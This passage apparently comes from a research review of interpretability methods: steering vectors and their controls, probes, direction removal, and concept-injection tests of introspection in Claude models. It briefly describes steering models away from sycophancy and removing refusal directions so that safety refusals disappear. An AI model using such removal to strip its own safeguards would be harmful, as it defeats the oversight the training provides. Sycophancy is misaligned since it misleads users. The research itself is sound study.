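A large effect can still be weak evidence if random vectors have large effects too. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy. They used 300 questions that stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with it. They measured the log-odds of the agreeing answer rather than judging text, and showed every question in both answer orders because Gemma chose option A 93 percent of the time. For comparison, they also steered with ten random vectors at the same dose.

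In Gemma, the sycophancy vector lowered the log-odds by 0.88. The random vectors lowered it by 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the sycophancy vector was about four standard deviations beyond their average. The effect in Qwen was more than twice as large, at 1.97, but it is a weaker demonstration because the random vectors lowered Qwen's log-odds by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The sycophancy vector was therefore only about one standard deviation beyond their average.

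When random vectors vary this much, one is a poor substitute for ten. Steering with a random vector can also change the result. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the "social" measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest doses. Comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one would attribute this kind of change to the concept.

Kelkar and colleagues also steered with vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge, which other researchers had built without sycophancy data. On average, these vectors had 68 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen, although they were nearly perpendicular to it. This supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that behaviour doesn't identify a single direction, at least in Gemma, where the comparison with random vectors is clear.

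### Dose curves that rise and fall

As the steering coefficient increases, judged trait expression often rises at first and then declines. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and imitations of pirates and of Marie Curie. Trait expression generally peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest ones. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

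The decline doesn't contradict the theoretical result that, in a simplified model, the total probability of a concept's words keeps rising with the dose. A judge grades whole answers, and an incoherent answer can't express much of a personality.

Steering also worked better for some behaviours than for others. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 that Llama reached with an ordinary prompt. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that steering can amplify a disposition but has trouble supplying facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Their ranking of the categories is less certain than the shape of the curves, because personas such as the pirate do better than personality traits in the dose sweep but much worse in the comparison with prompting.

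How the concept score changes with dose also depends on the layer. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts on two Gemma models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that as the dose increased, the score rose and then fell at earlier layers, but rose more or less throughout at later layers. At every layer, larger doses made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

Since the best dose varies so much, researchers usually try several and report the one that works best. Choosing the dose and measuring its effect on the same questions makes the effect look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues chose the dose on half of their instructions and measured its effect on the other half. Kelkar and colleagues also tuned the dose on separate data, although a few of their test questions had appeared in the tuning data for other runs.

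### A stricter test with mathematical concepts

Gangloff used mathematical concepts to check what steering validates, because these have exact definitions and relations to one another, whereas judging whether a text is angry is partly a matter of impression. The main experiments used two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and twelve pairs of concepts. In each pair, a broader "parent" concept includes a narrower "child" concept, as groups include abelian groups.

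Each model continued a text about the child while Gangloff added or subtracted the parent's vector at 15 doses from 0.005 to 2. Gangloff then ran the finished text through the same model without steering and projected the text's average activation onto the parent's vector to get the readout. A separate judge model compared each steered text with an unsteered one, in random order, and decided which was more about the parent.

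The readout tracked the dose only within a narrow range. In the larger model, that range was 0.15 to 0.55. In the smaller model, it was 0.36 to 0.55 when adding the vector and 0.24 to 0.55 when subtracting it. Weaker doses had no clear effect, and stronger ones made the text incoherent.

Readouts can mislead at doses beyond the window. Subtracting the parent's vector should lower the parent's readout, but at a dose of 1.3 it raised the readout by between 28 and 209 standard deviations. The readouts of the other concepts also rose, and the texts that Gangloff inspected contained stray punctuation. If the parent's readout had happened to fall instead, the same gibberish could have been mistaken for a very successful result.

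Even inside the window, the readout could change without the judge detecting a difference. Gangloff calibrated the readout and the judge on ordinary prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", using unsteered answers with an inserted sentence that was about the parent but didn't name it. The insertion raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations. The judge's net score (the share of comparisons decided for the edited text minus the share decided for the original) was +0.33. It was close to zero when the inserted sentences were about unrelated concepts, so the judge was responding to the content of the insertion rather than to the disruption.

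Steering at a dose of 0.55 moved the readout further than the inserted sentence had, by 0.21 standard deviations. But the judge's net score stayed between 0.00 and 0.01, and the judge rated the two texts the same in 95 to 98 percent of comparisons. Steering had changed the text in a way the concept vector detected, without adding content that the judge could find. Using the same vector to change the text and to measure the change is circular, even when the text is read in an unsteered run.

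The judge is less informative about texts on the child concept, because it detected inserted sentences about the parent only if they named it. Counting words works better for these texts. In the smaller model, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. So the vector influenced the text where the parent concept was already relevant, but didn't introduce the concept elsewhere.

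Specificity was also modest. On texts about the child, the parent's readout typically ranked 17th to 48th among 136 concepts by how far it moved. Inserting real sentences about the parent did no better, with ranks of 44th to 86th, so at least some of the poor specificity came from the readout, not steering.

### Reading a concept and writing its name

Gangloff explains the weak steering by comparing each concept vector with a writing vector, the direction that most strongly makes the model produce the concept's name. The writing vectors come from the Jacobian lens. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, roughly what unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09.

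To a first approximation, adding a concept vector at dose $\alpha$ pushes the activation along the writing vector by

$$\alpha \times \cos(v_{\text{concept}}, v_{\text{writing}})$$

The concept vector has a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.02 with the writing vector, so it needs 50 to 100 times the dose to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower doses. For emotions, the factor is 11 to 18.

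To check this, Gangloff ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much each vector raised its probability. The concept's name had a median rank of 1 for the writing vector. The table gives the name's median rank for steering with the concept vector at doses of 0.36 and 0.55.

| Concepts | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical, named by a common word such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
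| Other mathematical | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Most mathematical names have more than one token. For these, Gangloff used only the first token, which probably exaggerates the gap between emotions and mathematical concepts. But emotions still had a clear advantage in a related comparison limited to single-token names. Among twelve candidate names, an emotion's own writing vector was the closest to its concept vector 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 36 percent for mathematical concepts.

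Gangloff's suggested explanation is that texts about different emotions differ in tone, which affects almost every next word. In a mathematical text, the next word is more often a connective such as "therefore", whichever concept the text is about. If that is right, emotions are unusually easy to steer with, and success with them is weak evidence of how well the same recipe works for other concepts.

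### Closeness without inclusion

Gangloff's mathematical vectors reflect how many steps separate two concepts' definitions, but not which concept includes the other. Every field is a ring but not every ring is a field, so, relative to texts about the concept itself, texts about fields should score higher on "ring" than texts about rings score on "field". This asymmetry held for only 54 to 59 percent of 520 such pairs, not distinguishable from chance. Texts about $S_3$, a standard non-abelian group, even scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which are abelian. The vector apparently measures whether a text is about commutativity, including when the text is about its absence.

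The models had the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements such as "the integers are an abelian group" from false ones, and tested it on structures that were not in its training data. Its area under the curve was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, even when the false statements were near misses. Other averages also captured some of this information. For example, Gangloff took activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?", and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong to the structure from the average for those that do. On held-out objects, the resulting direction had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.89.

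The standard recipe therefore loses information that the model has, and judging how much steered text is "about" a concept would never reveal the loss. The problem is harder to see with emotions, because a text about anger is usually also angry.

### Why the best detector can steer poorly

A good probe can be a poor steering vector even if the model represents the concept along a simple direction. Imagine an activation with two numbers. The concept adds 1 to the first number, but both numbers also carry the same random noise $n$:

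$$h = (c + n,\; n)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers $c$ exactly. Its direction is $(1, -1)$. The difference between the two class means is $(1, 0)$, which is a worse detector because the noise remains, but it is exactly the change that the concept produces. A push of length one along the probe moves the first number by only 0.71, and it also lowers the second by 0.71, which the concept never does.

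Wu and colleagues found a gap of this kind in AxBench. They measured detection by the area under the curve. For steering, a judge graded each output from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. They then took the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
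| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts almost equally well but differ more than fivefold in steering. ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can be fairly good at both if it is trained for both. Wu and colleagues also steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into components without concept labels. Choosing the feature for each concept by how well it detected that concept raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

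Bhalla and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga. Their probes classified every training and test sentence correctly in all four models, but steering along the probe directions required large changes to the activations before the topic appeared in the text. The logit lens, which maps activations directly to the model's output vocabulary, generally gave directions that worked with smaller changes. The lens directions were nearly perpendicular to the probe directions, even when steering with either one succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that probes mostly detect the text the model has already processed, while the lens detects what it is about to generate.

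### More recent comparisons

Neither of these studies compared directions at an equal cost to the rest of the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did so for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They also tested the directions in between, using the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for noise as the best probe did in the toy example. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference in means. They measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

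Detection peaked at a smaller $\lambda$ than steering in every model and for both concepts. When the researchers repeated the comparison across layers, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the best probe detected the concept much better than the difference in means but had only 21 to 64 percent of its steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. An intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better still, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

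The difference in means is not always the better steering vector. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as one for JSON and one for plain text. The difference in means separated the cases best but barely steered the model, raising the success score from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. The finding that the best detector and the best steering vector can differ has held up better than any rule about which recipe steers best.

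Choosing a layer or an input by probe performance isn't reliable either. In the speech models tested in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 in one configuration and 0.64 in another. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation across individual medical questions between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

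*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could read factual concepts from layer 15, but the concepts were not yet aligned with the directions that determine the output, and steering there had no effect. Steering worked only at later layers, around layer 22. A failed steering test at layer 15 would therefore not have been a reason to reject the readout.

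Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is a good readout. Gangloff's writing vectors are about as good as a direction can be at producing a concept's name, so if steering validated reading, they should also be excellent readouts. Gangloff tested them on the smaller model's own reasoning about math problems, at 856 places where it was about to mention a concept for the first time. At 64 tokens before the mention, the writing vector distinguished these places from earlier points in the same text with an area under the curve of only 0.59. At 128 tokens it was 0.55, and two or three paragraphs ahead the signal was gone. As a readout, the vector would mostly have given a weak warning that the word was coming.

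## Removing a concept direction to see whether the model needs it

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to change a model's behaviour. The complementary test is to delete the direction from ordinary activations and check whether the behaviour remains. If the behaviour disappears, the direction was necessary for it, at least on the prompts tested.

Both "sufficient" and "necessary" need qualification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the concept. Deleting a direction might also destroy a behaviour on one set of prompts but not on another, where a different feature could take over.

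### How projection removal works

For a concept vector $v$ of length one, projection removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

With the toy activation $h = (1, 2, 5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 2.2. Removing the direction subtracts $2.2v = (1.32, 1.76, 0)$ from $h$ and leaves $(-0.32, 0.24, 5)$. The result has zero projection onto $v$, and the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ is unchanged.

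Removing a direction from an activation whose projection onto it is 2.2 has the same effect as steering with a dose of −2.2. Removal therefore has a dose too, but the activation determines it rather than the experimenter, and it can be very large. Suppose the projection is 2.2 for texts that express the concept and 1.8 for matched texts that don't. Both are 0.2 from the midpoint, but removal moves the projection to zero, which is ten times as far from the midpoint. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument about deleting the activity of single neurons.

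Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses a version that reduces the problem by returning the projection to its average instead of to zero:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the mean projection is 2, this subtracts only $0.2v$ in the example.

### Directions that steer but fail removal

In April 2026 an independent researcher published a forum post that compared steering with removal for two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, in models from four families. The researcher computed directions as a difference of means and by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Subtracting any of the directions reduced the behaviour steadily as the strength of the subtraction increased. Projecting them out at every token gave mixed results.

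| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 saved versions of the model |

The Mistral difference of means is a doubtful case. The post gives its area under the curve as 0.49, which is about chance, even though it makes a general claim that detection reached at least 0.91. If the direction didn't detect refusal, it isn't surprising that removing it didn't eliminate refusal.

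The researcher's explanation is that a difference of means can mix the concept with a correlated property of the text, such as formality or length. A small example shows why this could affect removal more than steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for formality, and the difference of means is $v = (0.28, 0.96)$, which is mostly formality. Steering with a dose of 5 still raises the concept by 1.4, and the experimenter can use a larger dose to raise it further. But removing $v$ from the activation $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.92, -0.27)$, so 92 percent of the concept remains. In general, if the activation contains only the concept, removal leaves a fraction $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of it, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the concept's direction.

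Removing the direction can even increase the concept. If an informal text has an activation of $(1, -1)$, its projection onto $v$ is −0.68, and subtracting that projection gives $(1.19, -0.35)$. Something similar may have happened in Gemma-2.

To test whether a direction is mixed in this way, the researcher deleted the main direction along which texts with the same label vary, then recomputed the difference of means. The post calls this whitening. If the new direction is close to the old one, the correlated property contributed little. The cosine between them was 1.00 for sycophancy in Llama-3 and at least 0.92 for refusal, but 0.54 in Gemma-2 and 0.12 in Mistral. In Gemma-2, removing the whitened direction lowered refusal by 17 points, whereas removing the original had raised it by 3.

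The proposed rule is to use the plain difference of means if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened one otherwise, then remove the chosen direction and raise an alarm if the behaviour doesn't reliably change. Over 22 cases, this gave 17 usable directions and 5 alarms. These results are weaker support for the rule than they seem, because the researcher fitted the threshold to the same 22 cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them identically. The alarms also don't predict failures, since the rule raises them only after the removal test has failed. The evidence is one author's post on two behaviours, so the mismatch between steering and removal is more convincing than the 0.80 cutoff.

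### Amnesic probing

Removal tests are older than most work on steering. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used one on BERT, an early Google language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

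A probe found the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing. Yet when that information was removed, the model's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94 percent. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut that accuracy to 62 percent. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

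Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to test whether any deletion of that size would do as much damage. The other gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its final step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage.

The random control was badly needed because the repeated classifiers removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions when the concept was syntactic dependencies (a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence). In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the tests and compared the original method with mean projection, which removes one difference of means for each label. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent. Accuracy was 94% before any removal.

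| Property | Repeated classifiers | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 9 | 5 | 79 | 94 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 15 | 5 | 65 | 94 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73 | 90 | 87 | 94 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions found by the repeated classifiers, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used those two properties. Mean projection gave evidence that BERT used all three. LEACE, which mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property, gave similar results, with accuracies of 87, 71 and 90 percent.

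The estimated importance of a property still depends heavily on the method. Removing dependencies lowered performance by 85 points with repeated classifiers, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. It is therefore safer to conclude that BERT used the property than to estimate how much it did so.

### Completeness and selectivity

A removal test is only informative if the intervention deletes the target concept and leaves other concepts alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity, and measure both with new probes trained on separate data. For a property with $k$ possible values, the completeness of a removal is

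$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the new probe's probabilities and an even split. Suppose the probe still gives a subject an 80 percent chance of being plural after an experimenter has removed grammatical number. The distance from an even split is 0.3 and $k$ is 2, so completeness is 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the probes for other properties change.

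Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". They intervened on the subject's number and checked whether the number of another nearby noun stayed the same. The repeated-classifier method had a completeness of only 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but, instead of deleting the property, pushes the activation to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity was 0.72.

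Their explanation is that English has no sentence whose subject lacks grammatical number, so activations with that property deleted may not correspond to any real input. The low completeness score is also hard to interpret, because the probes never saw such activations in training. Their confident answers may be errors rather than evidence that the information survived.

### Compensation by later layers

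A model can also make up for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers deleted one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same for individual attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. This self-repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though on some prompts it overshot the head's original effect.

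Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this isn't a reaction to the deletion at all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

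$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights, because they already oppose the core neurons in the intact model. If the core adds 5 to the score for "true" and a counterweight subtracts 2, removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5 without any component having to switch on. The evidence comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, so counterweights may not explain self-repair in longer text.

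Later layers can also recompute the missing information from other tokens. Srivastav tested such a case with a direction for output language in Qwen 3.5-2B. Without intervention, 89 percent of the characters in its answers were Chinese. Steering towards English at layer 18 cut this share to 0.3 percent. Removing the direction at any one early or middle layer left the share close to 89 percent, but removing the direction at the last layer, where no later layer could restore it, cut the share to 18 percent. Srivastav treats the direction as one part of a wider representation of language and doesn't claim it is strictly necessary.

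*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which deleting a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers already knew was tied to it, because other features and token positions carried the same information. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer steering.

A concept's direction changes with depth, so removing one fixed vector at every layer and token could miss most of the concept at some layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models and computed a separate difference of means at each layer. Across the stretches of layers where a concept took shape, the average cosine similarity between the first and last directions was only 0.285. A thorough test therefore needs a separate vector for each layer.

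### Concepts that occupy several directions

Even at one layer, a concept may need more than one direction. Subtracting the activation's projection onto the space that several directions span removes them all. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried this with up to five directions on two kinds of refusal. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B refused harmful requests because of their safety training, removing one direction was enough to suppress the refusals. But when the prompt told the models to refuse everything, removing five directions computed for that kind of refusal didn't suppress the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent.

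Removing the safety directions had little effect on instructed refusals either, although the two kinds of refusal are worded similarly. A null result for "refusal" may therefore mean that the experimenter computed the direction from one kind and tested it on the other.

The problem is milder for emotions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, removing the whole space spanned by six emotion vectors lowered the models' accuracy at recognising emotions more than removing one vector did, but some recognition remained.

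### Damage to other content

Removing more directions removes more of the concept, but also more of the other information the model uses. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, removal based on probes can, in the worst case, destroy every feature the task needs and still leave some of the concept behind. A drop in performance would then be very weak evidence that the model needs the concept.

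Random directions are a weaker control here than they are for steering. An experimenter can add a random vector of any length, but removing a direction takes out only the part of the activation that already lies along it. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Removing a concept direction could do more damage simply because more of the activation lies along it.

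*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) addresses this by comparing the removal of a seven-dimensional emotion space with the removal of 50 random seven-dimensional spaces. The emotion removal is scaled to change the activations by the same amount as the random one. Two changes of equal size can still have very different effects downstream.

Another safeguard is to check that removing the random direction changes the model's answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a direction for a response pattern that the researchers call derailing. In two runs of 50 answers each, removing this direction cut the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 answers, but 19 and 23 still derailed. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to general disruption.

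### Interpreting a null result

Suppose a probe detects a concept and steering along its direction changes the model's behaviour, but removing the direction does not. If the removal was complete and the test precise enough, the behaviour on the tested prompts did not depend on that direction at the layers and positions where the experimenter removed it. This undermines the claim that the probe reads the variable behind the behaviour. The probe may still be accurate, since BERT's activations contained phrase boundaries even though word prediction didn't need them. The model may also still use the concept, either for a different behaviour or for this one through another direction, layer or position.

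Small samples can also produce null results. With 50 independent answers per condition and a behaviour that occurs about 40 percent of the time, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference extends roughly 19 percentage points either way, so a real drop of 10 points would often go undetected.

Training a fresh probe on a later layer after the removal helps separate these explanations. If the probe recovers the concept, the model may have rebuilt it or carried it along another direction, so the null result is weak evidence about whether the model needs the concept. The experimenter can also replace the component with its value from a matched prompt instead of deleting it, so that the model doesn't have to process a sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural.

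## Injecting a concept and asking the model to name it

When the readout is the model's own report, the experimenter asks the model whether it notices anything and compares its answer with the anchor, the label on the injected vector. Lindsey ran this test on nine production Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The best model detected and named the injected concept about one time in five.

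### The experiment

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The vectors came from 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". For each word, Lindsey followed the "Tell me about" recipe, subtracting the mean over 100 other words, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from. The injection started after the explanation of the experiment, at the blank line before the question, and continued through every token of the answer. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the model, with 50 trials for each combination of strength and layer.

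Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, identified the right concept, and included a claim of noticing an injected thought no later than the first mention of the concept. The order matters because a model can also infer an injection from words it has already written. In one failed trial, the model denied any injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes, an inference anyone reading the sentence could have made.

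The grading instructions list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer, although a steered model might write that without having detected anything.

### Results in Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when the concept was injected at a strength of 2 in the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well. With 50 trials, a rate of 20 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percent. Guessing is unlikely to explain the successes, because the model had no list of words to choose from. The 100 sham trials produced no false claims, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

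The 20 percent is for the best of many combinations of layer and strength, so it is probably somewhat inflated. But Lindsey also tested the chosen layer at a strength of 2 on five new lists of 50 concepts each, including countries, famous people and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success on every list, so choosing the best combination can't account for the whole effect. It did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

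Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but among the others, performance did not closely follow capability. Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to matter more. Base models, which have had only that stage, often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected, and their correct detections never outnumbered these false claims. Some "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, also made many false claims. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to have detected "apple" or "elephant".

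The experiment can check only the model's claim to have detected a concept and the name it gives. Answers usually contain much more, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether these other details are true. With "constellations" injected, for example, Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing, and after some other injections it described emotional reactions.

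### Why the success rate rises and falls

At low strengths, the model usually denies detecting anything. The injection may be too weak to notice, but the model also fails to detect some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others.

Sometimes the concept affects the wording of a denial. In one answer with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". This is leakage, in which the concept affects the text without the model having recognised its own state.

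At high injection strengths, the model names the concept but doesn't answer the question. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At even higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, so the success rate peaks at intermediate strengths. At high strengths, incoherent answers lower the score, as they did for the judged persona traits. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers, assuming that the chance of detecting and naming the concept rises steadily with strength, that the chance of a coherent answer falls, and that the two are independent.

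| Strength | Detects and names | Coherent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The combined score rises and then falls as injection strength increases, even though each component moves in only one direction. In Lindsey's data, answers to unrelated questions mentioned the injected concept increasingly often as the strength increased. An experimenter who wants a dose-response curve should therefore plot detection, naming and coherence separately.

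### Random and negated vectors

Random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors before the model reported detecting any of them. Lindsey scaled random vectors to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for real concepts, and Opus 4.1 reported detecting an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The negatives of concept vectors were about as effective as the originals at strength 4.

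Neither kind of vector has an anchor, so only the model's claim to have detected an injection can be right or wrong. The words it gave included "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania" and had no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a particular concept is present, and most of the evidence for specificity comes from the name. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue from tests on other models that a model can detect an injection without being able to reliably identify the concept.

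### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey calls a model introspectively aware of a state if it can describe the state in a way that meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | Compares the named concept with the anchor |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | Changes the state and observes the report |
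| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through words the model has already written | Requires the claim of detection to come before the concept, or with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact that it is in the state before or while reporting it | Provides only indirect evidence |

Injection tests grounding most directly because the experimenter controls the state. Its test of accuracy is limited by how well the anchor describes the vector, and Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry other meanings for the model. The order requirement rules out the most obvious violations of internality.

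The fourth criterion is harder to test. Suppose an experimenter injects the vector for "love" while asking a model what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because the vector makes the word more likely. The answer would be accurate and grounded, and it wouldn't depend on earlier text. But the model would not have recognised anything about its state before the word appeared.

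Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought is meant to avoid this problem. A push towards the word "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so some further computation has to turn the push into an answer about the model's state. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and says the study doesn't demonstrate a metacognitive representation. The model might register only that something doesn't fit the context. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly ask whether detection involves a representation of the model's own state or just sensitivity to irregularity.

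Lindsey considers the "yes" more interesting than the name, because once the model has claimed to notice something, ordinary steering could supply the right word. The "yes" is better evidence of self-monitoring, but random vectors can trigger it, which makes the test difficult to interpret.

Other researchers define introspection differently. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) require an accurate report that is causally linked to the state it describes. Their definition would include a model that works out its state by reading its own transcript. Song and colleagues require the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute. Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition, which has the same purpose as the internality criterion.

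### Checks for simpler explanations

To test for a general push towards "yes", Lindsey injected the vectors while Opus 4.1 answered 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. At a strength of 2, "yes" answers didn't become more common. At much higher strengths, the answers became incoherent rather than affirmative. This rules out a strong general bias towards "yes", but a smaller bias could still change a hesitant "no" about injected thoughts without changing a confident "no" about penguins.

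Alternatively, the vector may make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to ask for a concept of the model's choice if it detected nothing, which let the model talk about the concept without claiming to detect an injection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 9 of 50 trials (18 percent), one fewer than a 20 percent rate would give.

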